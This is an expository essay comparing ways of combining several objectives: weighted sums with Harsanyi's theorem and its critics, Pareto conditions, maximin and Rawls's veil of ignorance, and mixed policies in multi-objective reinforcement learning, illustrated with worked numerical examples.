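# Combining several objectives: weighted sums, maximin, leximin and softmin compared

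## Objectives, scores and rules for combining them

A choice has several objectives when the options do well by some standards and badly by others. Welfare economists face such choices when a policy helps some people and hurts others, engineers when a design is fast but expensive, and moral philosophers when keeping a promise would do harm. An aggregation rule is a fixed method for ranking the options using their scores on each objective. The weighted sum, maximin, leximin and softmin are all aggregation rules, and they can disagree so much that one ranks an option first and another ranks it last.

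An objective is any one of the things the chooser is after, whether a goal, one person's welfare or a moral principle. A score is a number for how well an option does on one objective, higher being better, and an option's profile is the list of its scores, one for each objective. Take four options with scores on five objectives:

| Option | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
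| A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 41 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 28 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 20 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 36 | 4 |

The two right-hand columns make sense only if scores on different objectives are comparable, which in practice they often are not.

### What dominance settles

Some comparisons need no combining rule. One option Pareto-dominates another when it scores at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one. In *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making*, Emmerich and Deutz (2025) illustrate this with four cars and a buyer who wants a low price and a high top speed. A BMW at 50,000 euros and 210 km/h dominates a Lincoln limousine at 60,000 euros and 130 km/h. Neither the BMW nor a VW Beetle at 3,000 euros and 120 km/h dominates the other, because the Beetle is cheaper and the BMW is faster. No car dominates a Ferrari at 100,000 euros and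 232 km/h, because it is the fastest of the four. Dominance therefore eliminates only the Lincoln, and the buyer still needs a way to choose among the other three.

The four options in the table compare much like the cars. D dominates C because it ties on the first objective (4 to 4) and wins on the other four (5 to 4, then 9 to 4 three times). B also dominates C, with four wins and a tie on the fifth objective. In every other pair, each option wins on at least one objective. A beats B, C and D on each of the first four objectives and loses to all of them on the fifth, while B beats D on the first two objectives and loses on the other three. Since C is dominated, A, B and D make up the Pareto front, the set of attainable profiles that no other attainable profile beats on one objective without losing on another.

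Only the fifth objective keeps B and D on the Pareto front. Without it, A beats every other option on all four remaining objectives, with a score of ten on each. Adding an objective can instead enlarge the front, as when the car buyer decides that length matters too. The eight-metre Lincoln then returns to the front, which now includes all four cars.

Dominance settles few comparisons between options because it assumes little about people's preferences. Endriss (2010) points out in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* that it doesn't require comparing one person's welfare with another's or measuring how strongly anyone prefers anything. It needs only a ranking of the options on each objective. But when people divide a stock of goods, giving everything to one person is Pareto-efficient, provided that person always wants more, because any other division takes something away from them.

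### Two strengths of Pareto, and anonymity

Dominance also leads to two requirements on rules. A rule meets strong Pareto if raising one score and lowering none always makes a profile better. It meets weak Pareto if raising every score always makes a profile better. The two requirements differ only when some scores tie, as they do with C. No option beats C on all five objectives, because A loses to it on the fifth, B ties with it there, and D ties with it on the first. Strong Pareto puts B and D above C, while weak Pareto allows a rule to rank all three equally, as a rule based only on the last column of the table would. Writers use "the Pareto principle" for either version. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives both, while *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adopts the weak one.

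Even weak Pareto rules out some measures that people use. Hall and colleagues give the example of the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality. In their example, one decision gives two people costs of 1 and 2, and another gives them costs of 3 each. Lower costs are better, so both people do better under the first decision. But its Gini index is 1/6 and the second's is 0, so a planner who minimised the index would choose the second.

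There are objections to weak Pareto. Suppose two men both prefer fighting a duel to not fighting, because each overestimates his chance of winning. Their agreement is poor evidence that the duel is a good idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the principle is more plausible where there is no uncertainty. That seems right, because the duel is no longer a counterexample if the scores record how things turn out rather than what the men expected.

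Anonymity requires that swapping scores between objectives leaves a profile exactly as good as before, so the rule favours no particular objective. Together with strong Pareto, it ranks some pairs of profiles that dominance alone cannot. For example, neither (2, 7) nor (8, 3) dominates the other, but anonymity makes (8, 3) exactly as good as (3, 8), which dominates (2, 7). Anonymity does not help to rank A, B and D, because none dominates another even when their scores are put in ascending order: (1, 10, 10, 10, 10), (4, 6, 6, 6, 6) and (4, 5, 9, 9, 9).

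Hall and colleagues consider anonymity natural where everyone has equal standing, but possibly wrong where some have priority from the start. Whether to impose it therefore depends on the objectives.

### People, goals and principles

The same mathematics applies whatever the five columns stand for. The economist Kenneth Arrow built his framework for combining the preferences of many people, but its definitions apply unchanged when criteria replace the people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* describes several such uses. Kenneth May used the framework in 1954 for one person weighing several criteria, Arrow and Raynaud applied it to industrial decisions in 1986, and the philosopher Susan Hurley examined the case where the criteria are moral values. The justification for any particular rule, however, doesn't automatically carry over from people to criteria.

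When each objective is one person's welfare, a low score is a loss to that person, who can object to it. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey (2012), in *Egalitarianism and the Separateness of Persons*, illustrate this with two ten-year-olds, Albert and Bob, whose sight is considerably impaired. Each has a welfare of 0.8, where 1 corresponds to excellent sight. A stranger can intervene to keep things as they are. In the first case, without the intervention, Albert has an even chance of gaining full sight or losing a little more of what he has. In the second case, Bob has the chance of gaining full sight and Albert has only the risk of loss. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey argue that for some sizes of loss the stranger may choose not to intervene in the first case but not in the second, where the stranger could tell Albert only that he bore the risk for Bob's sake.

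Suppose the possible loss is 0.1. The expected scores of Albert and Bob are then (0.85, 0.80) in the first case and (0.75, 0.90) in the second. Both pairs add up to 1.65, so an equal-weight sum ranks the cases equally, while the minimum falls from 0.80 to 0.75. This difference appears only if the profile holds expected welfare. If it holds final outcomes, the two cases contain the same numbers whichever way the chance event turns out, though possibly in a different order, so any anonymous rule that uses only outcomes will treat them the same. Whether a rule respects people's claims against each other therefore depends on what goes into the profile as well as on the rule itself.

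Goals are different, because a low score on a goal need not wrong anyone. In *Value-Focused Thinking*, the decision analyst Ralph Keeney separates fundamental objectives, which matter in themselves, from means objectives, which matter only for what they help bring about. For an oil pipeline, following the authorised safety procedures is a means to sound construction, which is a means to fewer accidents, which is a means to fewer deaths and less environmental damage. A planner who scores the procedures and the accidents alongside the deaths counts the same deaths several times. A planner who goes by the lowest score could instead reject a pipeline that kills nobody because it scored poorly on procedures. Both mistakes come from the list of objectives, not the arithmetic of the rule, and the remedy is to shorten the list.

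Anonymity is also harder to justify for objectives. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) describes a public transport system that aims for short journeys and low pollution. If economists can price the working time that commuters lose, and the operator has to buy pollution credits on a market, then both objectives can be converted into money, but there is no reason to expect the same rate for each.

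A moral principle is not a person who can lose out, but it isn't a mere means either. Arrow's impossibility theorem says that no rule based on rankings alone can meet a short list of reasonable conditions and also handle every possible combination of rankings. The theorem relies on the fact that people can rank the same options in any way. Hurley argued that it does not apply to someone weighing moral values, because a moral criterion ranks given options in only one way.

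In a second version of the moral reading, a person is unsure which of several principles is true, rather than accepting them all. Where the theories' assessments are comparable, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, recommend multiplying each theory's assessment of an option by the probability that the theory is right, then adding the results. This is a weighted sum with probabilities as weights. It deliberately violates anonymity, since a theory the person thinks is 90% likely should count for more than one they think is 10% likely.

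### From requirements to rules

An aggregation rule must produce a ranking, so it must be able to compare any two profiles, and its comparisons must never form a cycle. Some natural procedures fail this test, such as preferring whichever profile scores higher on more objectives. Among the profiles (3, 2, 1), (2, 1, 3) and (1, 3, 2), the first beats the second on two objectives, the second beats the third on two, and the third beats the first on two. May thought something like this explained experiments in which people's choices between pairs of options formed cycles.

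Rescaling can cause a subtler failure. If we divide each objective's numbers by their spread across the available options before adding them, changing one option can change how two others rank. Hall and colleagues give an example, again with costs. Decision x costs two people (2, 4), y costs them (4, 2), and z costs them (3, 3). Both spreads are 2, and x and y tie at 3. If z alone changes to (1, 8), the spreads become 3 and 6, x comes to 4/3 and y to 5/3, and x wins. Anyone who can add a bad option can exploit this. A rule that compares two profiles using only their own scores avoids this problem.

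Hall and colleagues use a theorem from the welfare literature that applies when there are at least three outcomes to rank. If the ranking avoids that kind of dependence on third options, satisfies weak Pareto, and survives small errors in the numbers (continuity), the theorem guarantees that a single continuous function of the profile reproduces the whole ranking. This is why many discussions of aggregation are about which formula to maximise. Leximin is an exception because, as Endriss notes, no such function can reproduce its ranking of profiles.

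A planner could also compute the Pareto front and let a person choose from it, without using an explicit rule. Roijers and colleagues see a good case for this, because choosing among actual alternatives can be much easier than fixing weights for hypothetical trade-offs. They add that the person still applies some rule, if only implicitly. May's circular preferences are a reason to doubt that this rule is always consistent. This approach also requires a person to ask and time to ask them, so an agent that has to act by itself needs an explicit rule.

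The four rules work as follows.

- The weighted sum multiplies each score by a fixed weight for its objective and adds the results, so that with equal weights it ranks the options by their plain sums.
- Maximin ranks profiles by their lowest score and ignores all the others.
- Leximin compares the lowest scores, then, if these tie, the second lowest, and so on upwards until it finds a difference.
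- Softmin ranks profiles by −(1/β) ln Σ exp(−βu), where u runs over the scores and the sharpness β sets how far the rule leans towards the lowest one: near zero it ranks like the sum, and as β grows it approaches maximin.

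## The weighted sum

The weighted sum ranks options by w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ, where uᵢ is the score on objective i and wᵢ is its weight. With positive weights it satisfies strong Pareto, and if the weights are also equal, it satisfies anonymity. Equal weights put A first among the four options in the table, with 41 points to D's 36, even though A's score of 1 on the fifth objective is the lowest in the table.

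### A constant rate of exchange

In a weighted sum, a gain of wᵢ/wⱼ points on objective j makes up for a loss of one point on objective i, however low either score is. A's score on the fifth objective could drop from 1 to −3 and A would still beat D, by 37 to 36. That drop lowers A's total by the same amount as a drop from 10 to 6 would.

Changing the weights changes the rate at which one objective trades off against another, but that rate still doesn't depend on the scores. Suppose the fifth objective has weight w and the others have weight 1. Then A's total is 40 + w and D's is 27 + 9w, so D ranks above A when w is greater than 1.625. Raising w makes the fifth objective count for more at every score, including scores that didn't worry the planner.

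A weighted sum trades points at a constant rate, but the rate need not be constant in whatever the points measure. If a person's score is the logarithm of their income, an extra thousand dollars adds more points for a poor person than for a rich one, so a planner who weights the scores equally will favour giving the money to the poor person. Much of the dispute about weighted sums is about whether the scores already include a correction like the logarithm.

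### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for weighted sums is the one that the economist John Harsanyi gave in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). It concerns prospects, meaning lists of possible outcomes with their probabilities, such as a coin toss between two options. Harsanyi wrote about people's preferences, but the argument has the same form for any list of objectives. It has three premises:

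- **Expected utility for each objective.** On each objective, we can give every outcome a number such that one prospect ranks above another exactly when its probability-weighted average is higher.
- **Expected utility overall.** The overall ranking of prospects has the same structure, with its own numbers.
- **Pareto for prospects.** A prospect that ranks at least as high as another on every objective ranks at least as high overall, and if it also ranks higher on some objective, it ranks higher overall.

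*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) sets out the four axioms of expected utility theory. Any two prospects can be compared (completeness), and the comparisons are transitive (transitivity). Mixing two prospects with the same chance of a third doesn't change how they rank (independence). If three prospects rank in strict order, some gamble between the best and the worst is better than the middle one, and another is worse (continuity).

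These premises imply that the overall score is a weighted sum of the objectives' scores, with positive weights and possibly an added constant. This is surprising because none of the premises refers to adding one objective to another.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove the two-person case using an example with fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least, so each of their scales runs from 0 for a coconut to 1 for a banana. The overall scale runs from 0, when both get coconuts, to 1, when both get bananas. Ann's score for an apple is a, meaning she is indifferent between an apple and a gamble that gives her a banana with probability a and a coconut otherwise. Bob's score for a strawberry, s, is defined the same way. The task is to find x, the overall score of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry.

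In the first of two coin tosses, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob his strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob his strawberry. Both tosses give Ann an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Neither has any reason to prefer one toss, so by Pareto the two are equally good overall. If (apple, strawberry) scores x and (coconut, coconut) scores 0, the overall value of the first toss is x/2. The overall value of the second is half the score of (apple, coconut) plus half the score of (coconut, strawberry). So x is the sum of those two scores.

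We still need to find the scores of (apple, coconut) and (coconut, strawberry). If Bob has a coconut either way, swapping Ann's apple for her equivalent banana gamble makes no difference to anyone. The score of (apple, coconut) is therefore a times w, where w is the score of (banana, coconut). By the same reasoning, the score of (coconut, strawberry) is s times v, where v is the score of (coconut, banana). Hence x = wa + vs.

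A critic of adding should look at the comparison of the two tosses. Someone who dislikes inequality may well prefer the first toss, which never leaves one person with a favourite fruit and the other with a coconut. Pareto for prospects rules out this preference because Ann and Bob each have the same prospects in both tosses, which differ only in how Ann's luck is correlated with Bob's.

In *Harsanyi's trick*, Schwarz (2022) derives the weighted sum from a single equation. If the overall score depends only on the profile, and we extend both the overall score and the separate scores to gambles by averaging, then the score of an average profile must equal the average of the profiles' scores. Only a weighted sum, possibly with a constant added, satisfies this for all profiles. Schwarz applies the argument to holidays that differ in distance and duration, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If we like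 (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally and prefer both to staying at home for no time at all, the value of every holiday has to be distance plus duration. But the argument leaves open whether distance is measured in kilometres or in their logarithm, and the sum cannot be right for both. Schwarz concludes that the theorem is a trick, because its conclusion comes entirely from assumptions that look like mere bookkeeping.

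A reader replied below the post that any proof of a surprising conclusion from plausible premises would count as a trick by this standard. That's fair, but the holiday example is still important because kilometres and log-kilometres rank gambles between near and far destinations differently. At most one of them can therefore be the scale that the expected-utility premise requires.

### What the scores measure

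Amartya Sen and later John Weymark objected that Harsanyi's scores may have nothing to do with welfare. Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, explain the point with someone who prefers an even chance of $1,000 or nothing to a certain $500. In the expected-utility numbers, the step from $500 to $1,000 is then larger than the step from nothing to $500. This may be only because the person enjoys taking risks, not because the second $500 would do them more good than the first. Cubing every prospect's utility would change the sizes of the steps but keep the prospects in the same order. The original numbers are special only in that they let us evaluate a prospect by averaging. Greaves (2017) sums up the objection in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*: Harsanyi may have shown that overall good is a sum of these utilities without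 connecting them to well-being at all.

Mongin and Pivato think that critics have often claimed too much. The axioms leave open whether the utilities measure welfare, which is different from showing that they don't, and economists have since proposed several sets of further axioms that would establish that they do. Even without that result, if we use any other scores that rank the prospects on each objective in the same way, the overall ranking is given by a sum of transformed scores, f₁(u₁) + … + fₙ(uₙ), where each f is increasing. The trade-off between two objectives therefore still doesn't depend on the level of a third.

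This weaker result allows many more rules than the plain sum. Each f can flatten as its score rises, so that a point counts for more on an objective with a low score. Softmin fits this form because it ranks profiles by a sum of terms −exp(−βu), but maximin doesn't, because whether a gain on one objective counts depends on whether another objective scores lower.

For objectives that are not people, the planner has to supply the attitude to risk. Suppose pollution is scored from 0 to 10. If an even chance of 0 or 10 is exactly as good, as far as pollution goes, as a certain 5, the score can be added as it is. If the certain 5 is better, the planner should first convert the score to a scale on which a gamble is exactly as good as getting its average score for certain. Harsanyi's argument supports adding only scores that pass this test, and many of the scores that people add in practice have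 never been tested this way.

### Diamond's coin

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967), Peter Diamond challenged the premise that the overall ranking follows expected utility theory. Suppose a planner can either give a good to the first of two people, with scores (1, 0), or toss a fair coin between (1, 0) and (0, 1). The sum is 1 in every case, so an equal-weight planner is indifferent. Diamond thought the planner should toss the coin, because it gives the second person a "fair shake". Mark Machina later described a mother who has one present for two children and would rather draw lots than hand it directly to either child. Expected utility theory cannot account for her preference, because under the theory a gamble is never better than its best possible outcome.

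Mongin and Pivato report two replies from Harsanyi. The first was that a planner should meet the ordinary standards of rationality, to which Sen answered that those standards were what was in dispute. The second, deeper reply was that before anyone knew who would be the first person and who the second, each had an equal chance of being the lucky one. Harsanyi called this the "great lottery of life" and argued that once we take it into account, another toss adds no fairness. Simon Grant and colleagues have since questioned whether lotteries over who one is should obey the same axioms as lotteries over what happens. Harsanyi's second reply also seems a weak answer to give the second child, who already knows which child she is.

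The coin also shows why uncertainty makes trouble for every rule other than the sum. The toss gives average scores of (0.5, 0.5), whose minimum is 0.5. Yet whichever way the coin lands, the lowest score is 0. A planner can average the scores and then combine them, or combine the scores in each outcome and then average:

| Rule | Average, then combine | Combine, then average |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 1 |
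| Minimum | 0.5 | 0 |
| Product | 0.25 | 0 |

Schwarz's equation implies that only weighted sums, with or without an added constant, make the two columns agree for every prospect. Anyone who uses another rule has to choose an order, and both orders have drawbacks.

Averaging scores before applying a rule can lead a planner to choose a prospect that is worse by that same rule in every possible outcome. Mongin and Pivato give an example from the legal scholars Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico, in which one prospect yields (3, 1) for certain and another yields (4, 0) or (0, 4) on a coin toss. The average scores are (3, 1) and (2, 2), so maximin applied to averages prefers the toss, by 2 to 1. But the lowest score after the toss is always 0, while the certain prospect's lowest score is 1. This violates statewise dominance, the principle that a prospect is better if its outcome is better in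 every state of the world. Mongin and Pivato note that decision theorists find this principle compelling even when they reject the rest of expected utility theory.

Combining people's scores before averaging over chances can lead a planner to choose a prospect that nobody prefers. Suppose one prospect gives two people scores of (9, 81) or (81, 9) with equal chances, and another gives them (25, 64) or (64, 25), also with equal chances. Both people expect 45 from the first and 44.5 from the second, so both prefer the first. If the planner adds the square roots of the final scores, which gives extra weight to whoever has less, the first prospect totals 3 + 9 = 12 in either outcome and the second totals 5 + 8 = 13. The planner therefore picks the second.

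The weighted sum avoids both problems, but it gives no value to the fair chance that Diamond's coin toss provides. This matters considerably when the objectives represent people, who can be owed a chance of winning, but not when they are properties such as speed and fuel economy.

### Unanimity about prospects

Some philosophers and economists accept the override. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list several who keep the Pareto principle for outcomes under certainty and deny it for prospects. These writers argue that the planner knows somebody will end up with 9, even though nobody knows who, and that no single person's prospect contains this information. According to Adler and Sanchirico, a planner who combines first will typically spend more on preventing pandemics, terrorist attacks and natural disasters, which expose everyone to a small risk and then harm a few people very badly. The obvious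 reply is that the planner is acting for people who all prefer the other prospect. I don't think the examples settle this, and a reader who sides with the planner has a reason to reject Harsanyi's premise.

The premise faces a separate difficulty when people disagree about probabilities. The duellists in the previous section agreed to fight only because each overestimated his chances. Mongin and Pivato give a numerical version. Person A thinks one state of the world has probability 0.6 and the other 0.4, and person B thinks the reverse. A project gives A 20 in the first state and −10 in the second, and gives B −10 and 20. Both favour the project because each expects 8 from it and 0 without it, but each thinks the state in which the other loses is the more likely one.

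Mongin proved in 1995 that the theorem fails under such disagreements. If two people differ in both their utilities and their probabilities, and they rank at least one pair of prospects alike, then no overall ranking can follow expected utility theory and also respect the Pareto principle for prospects. The reason is that, with two states, the weighted sum of two people's expected utilities has four terms, one for each person in each state, while the planner's expected utility has only two. The four terms reduce to two if the people share their probabilities or their utilities, but generally not otherwise.

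Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed applying the Pareto principle only to prospects whose relevant probabilities everyone agrees on. This restores a weighted sum of utilities for final outcomes, and makes the planner's probabilities a weighted average of the individuals' probabilities. Mongin and Pivato answer with a case in which two people have private information. Three states have probabilities 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49. A learns that the third is false and B learns that the first is false, so A is now about 96% sure of the first state and B is about 96% sure of the third. A bet that pays 100 in either of those states looks excellent to both, and they agree on its chance of paying. But their combined information rules out both states, so the second state is the true one and the bet will pay nothing.

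None of this affects a single agent that pursues several goals, because it evaluates all of them with the same probabilities. In this respect, Harsanyi's theorem applies better to goals than to the people he had in mind. But a single agent may still lack usable probabilities. *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* stresses that Harsanyi's version of the theorem requires precise information about risk, which people facing real decisions often don't have.

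### How far the theorem stretches

Real planners will not satisfy the premises exactly. Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, considers the case where the Pareto principle holds only approximately. Suppose that when one prospect is at least as good as another on every objective, the planner scores it at most ε lower. Nascimento proves that some weighted sum is then within ε/2 of the planner's score for every prospect. If the planner's scores run from 0 to 100 and the violations never exceed 2 points, a weighted sum reproduces every score to within 1 point. The bound is uninformative when ε is as large as the whole range, since a constant would then fit as well. The result relaxes only the Pareto premise. It still assumes expected utility for the objectives and for the planner, so it does not answer Diamond's objection.

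One can also relax completeness, the premise that an objective ranks every pair of prospects. A set of utility functions then represents the objective better than a single one. Mongin and Pivato describe work by Eric Danan, Thibault Gajdos and Jean-Marc Tallon in which the planner's set of utilities consists of weighted sums of the individuals' utilities. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) extends this work with aggregation rules that respect kinds of unanimity missing from the earlier work.

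Harsanyi's theorem does not specify the weights. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, discuss a choice for five kindergarten children. One option gives four of them 1,001 toys each and lets the fifth die of an illness. The other cures the fifth and gives the rest 1,000 toys each. Harsanyi's premises allow any positive weights, including a weight for the fifth child so small that four extra toys outweigh her life. Peitler and Schlag rule this out by adding anonymity and further axioms, which together require the planner to put everyone's scores on a common scale from 0 to 1 before summing them.

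Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Collective decisions under uncertainty*, depart further from Harsanyi by dropping the premise that the overall ranking follows expected utility theory. Their planner calculates the weighted sum of expected scores under each weighting in a set, and ranks options by the lowest result. This is the ordinary weighted sum if the set contains only one weighting, and maximin if it contains every possible weighting. Suppose two people's weights add up to 1 and each can range from 0.3 to 0.7. Then a certain (1, 0) is worth 0.3 and Diamond's coin is worth 0.5, so the planner tosses the coin. But because the rule averages over outcomes first, it can prefer a gamble even when every possible outcome is worth less than the certain alternative. In Adler and Sanchirico's case, it values the toss at 2 and the certain (3, 1) at 1.6, although the outcome will be worth only 1.2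 however the coin lands.

### Options that no weights select

Harsanyi's theorem leaves a planner free to choose the weights, but when the list of options is finite, some reasonable options may not win under any weights. For example, none of the profiles (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front. If the first objective has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, the weighted sums are 10w, 10 − 10w and 4. At least one of the first two sums is always 5 or more, so the balanced option, (4, 4), never wins, and changing the weights only switches the choice between the two extremes.

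On a plot with one objective on each axis, profiles with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. Maximising the sum means moving this line outwards as far as it can go while still touching an attainable profile. The line can end up touching the front where it bulges outwards, but not where it dents inwards. The profile (4, 4) is in a dent, below the line from (10, 0) to (0, 10), so no weights select it. If the balanced profile were (6, 6) instead, it would win for every w between 0.4 and 0.6.

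Option B in the four-option table has the same problem. With equal weights on the first four objectives, the choice switches from A to D as the fifth weight passes 1.625, and B never comes first. No other non-negative weights put B first either, because an even mixture of A and D has average scores of (7, 7.5, 9.5, 9.5, 5), which beat B's (6, 6, 6, 6, 4) on every objective. In any finite list, an option comes first or ties for first under some non-negative weights exactly when no mixture of the options beats it on every objective.

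Whether that is a defect of the sum or of B depends on whether the planner can mix options and whether averages are what matters. If the planner chooses once and cannot undo the result, tossing a coin between A and D means a half chance of scoring 1 on the fifth objective, whereas B guarantees at least 4 on every objective. If the choice recurs every day and the scores accumulate, the planner will get close to the average and has little reason to choose B.

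### Random mixing and ties

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from numerical rewards how to act. A deterministic policy fixes one action for each situation, while a stochastic policy can choose at random. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* that weighted sums can miss Pareto-optimal policies when only deterministic policies are allowed. With stochastic policies, the attainable average scores form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and no dents, so every Pareto-optimal policy maximises the weighted sum for some set of positive weights.

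This repair is incomplete because a point can maximise the sum without being its only maximiser. Qiu and colleagues illustrate this with two actions whose rewards are (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). Random mixing makes every point on the line between them attainable, including the balanced (0.5, 0.5). Unequal weights make one of the pure actions the only maximiser. The balanced point therefore maximises the sum only under equal weights, where every point on the line ties at 0.5, and a program that searches for a maximum may return any of them.

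In *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, Luo and Pappas (2026) study problems in which an agent acts indefinitely and wants to keep several long-run average costs low. They show that the Pareto front consists of flat pieces whose corners are deterministic policies, and that policies at neighbouring corners differ in exactly one situation. For any weights, some corner is optimal, so an agent that uses a weighted sum never needs to randomise. A non-linear rule may have its best point in the middle of a flat piece, which the agent can reach only by mixing deterministic policies, though it never needs to mix more of them than there are objectives.

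*FairDICE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of a non-linear rule. An agent chooses between one action with rewards (1, 4) and another with rewards (3, 1), and wants to maximise the product of its two average rewards. If it takes the first action with probability p, the averages are 3 − 2p and 1 + 3p, and their product is 3 + 7p − 6p². This is highest at p = 7/12, or about 0.583, where the averages are about (1.83, 2.75) and the product is about 5.04. Always taking the first action gives a product of 4, and always taking the second gives 3.

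Maximising the product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms, which lets us look for weights that would lead to the same choice. Near the best point, the logarithm of each objective's average score rises at a rate of one over that average, so the matching weights are 1/1.83 ≈ 0.5455 and 1/2.75 ≈ 0.3636. Under these weights the first action scores 0.5455 + 4 × 0.3636 = 2, the second scores 3 × 0.5455 + 0.3636 = 2, and so does every mixture of them. The agent therefore has no reason to choose the best point over (1, 4), (3, 1) or the equal split (2.2, 2.2). If the first weight rises to 0.56, the agent should always take the second action.

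The order matters here too, because the case for mixing depends on averaging each reward before multiplying. An agent that multiplied the rewards from each action and then averaged the products would get 4p + 3(1 − p), which is highest when it always takes the first action.

Kim and colleagues also show how to break the tie. Their method learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour and penalises the agent for departing from it. In the example, the records contain the first action 70% of the time. With the penalty, the best mixture for the product takes the first action with probability about 0.661, and the matching weights become 0.5959 and 0.3352. A weighted sum with those weights and the same penalty is maximised only by that mixture. The maximum is unique because the penalty is curved, although the sum itself is still flat. The planner also needs the right weights beforehand. Kim and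 colleagues' method finds them while maximising the product. Searching by trial and error means training a policy for each candidate set of weights, which becomes impractical as the number of objectives grows.

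## Maximin, which judges an option by its lowest score

Maximin ranks options only by their lowest score, so it puts A last in the four-option table, although A has the highest sum. B, C and D tie at 4 even though B and D dominate C, so maximin violates strong Pareto. It still satisfies weak Pareto, because raising every score also raises the lowest one.

Under maximin, unlike a weighted sum, the value of an extra point depends on whether it goes to the lowest score. If D's first score rises from 4 to 5, D moves ahead of B and C. A further rise to 6 doesn't improve D's maximin value, because its second score, 5, is then the lowest. No gain in the other scores, however large, makes up for a drop in the lowest one.

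A planner can break ties by choosing, among the profiles with the highest minimum, the one with the largest sum. Grand-Clément (2026) uses this rule in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* to prove that at least one maximin choice lies on the Pareto front, provided the attainable profiles form a closed and bounded set. Any profile that dominated the chosen one would have at least as high a minimum and a larger sum, so the rule would have selected it instead. In the table, this tie-break selects D.

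Most points on the Pareto front, however, are never optimal under maximin. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, the attainable profiles fill a four-sided region with corners (0, 4), (0.5, 4), (1, 2) and (1, 0). No profile scores above 1 on the first objective, so the best possible minimum is 1, and every profile from (1, 1) to (1, 2) achieves it. Of these, only (1, 2) is on the Pareto front, which runs from (1, 2) to (0.5, 4).

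### Worst outcomes and worst-off people

Maximin has two uses. The first is choosing when the outcome is uncertain, where the numbers are what one option would yield in different circumstances. The statistician Abraham Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) is a standard reference for this use. The philosopher John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1999) gives an example with gains and losses in hundreds of dollars. The table here adds two final columns, for the lowest payoff and the plain average.

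| Decision | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 | Lowest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −7 | 8 | 12 | −7 | 4.33 |
| Second | −8 | 7 | 14 | −8 | 4.33 |
| Third | −5 | 6 | 8 | −5 | 3 |

Maximin picks the third decision, which can lose at most $500. Someone who thought the three circumstances equally likely would expect $300 from it and about $433 from either of the others.

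In the second use, the columns are people or objectives, and every number in the row applies at once. Grand-Clément shows that maximising the lowest of several objectives is mathematically the same problem as planning for the worst of several scenarios. But the reasons for doing each differ, and Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, calls the two rules "two very different things".

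Rawls's difference principle requires social and economic inequalities to benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. Economists often call it maximin and apply it to welfare. Rawls avoided that name, partly because it suggests that the argument for the principle depends on extreme fear of risk. He also measured people's positions by primary goods, such as rights, opportunities, income and wealth, rather than by welfare. The principle applies only to a society's basic institutions, and only after they have secured equal liberties and fair equality of opportunity. Most of the dispute below concerns the simpler welfare version.

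### Behind the veil of ignorance

Rawls imagines people choosing the principles for their society without knowing their own talents, wealth or social position. He calls this lack of knowledge the veil of ignorance, and the imagined situation the original position. He observes that his principles are the ones a person would choose if an enemy were going to assign that person's place in society. Nobody in the original position believes in such an enemy, so Rawls needs to explain why they would be this cautious.

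He grants that maximin is a poor guide to most choices under uncertainty. Following the economist William Fellner, he gives three conditions that make it plausible:

- The chooser cannot know the probabilities, or has very little basis for estimating them.
- The chooser cares little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The other options have possible outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

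Rawls argues that the original position meets all three conditions to a high degree. The veil of ignorance hides the probabilities. His principles guarantee a satisfactory minimum, including basic liberties that the parties would not risk for more money. Maximising utility might in some circumstances justify serfdom, or at least serious losses of liberty.

Rawls also has an argument that doesn't depend on risk. The parties start from an equal division, since nobody has grounds to demand more or a reason to accept less. They allow an inequality only if everyone gains from it. Those who gain least have something like a veto, so the others have to justify their larger gains to them. This argument supports maximin as a rule for dividing goods among people, but not as a rule for choosing between gambles.

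### Harsanyi's objections

John Harsanyi, whose theorem supports the weighted sum, reviewed the first edition of Rawls's book in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975). He imagines a person in New York with two job offers. One is a dull, badly paid job in the city, and the other is an excellent job in Chicago that requires a flight with a tiny chance of a fatal crash. Because death is worse than a poor job, maximin requires taking the New York job, however safe the plane and however good the Chicago job, just as it would rule out ever crossing a street, which also carries a small risk of death.

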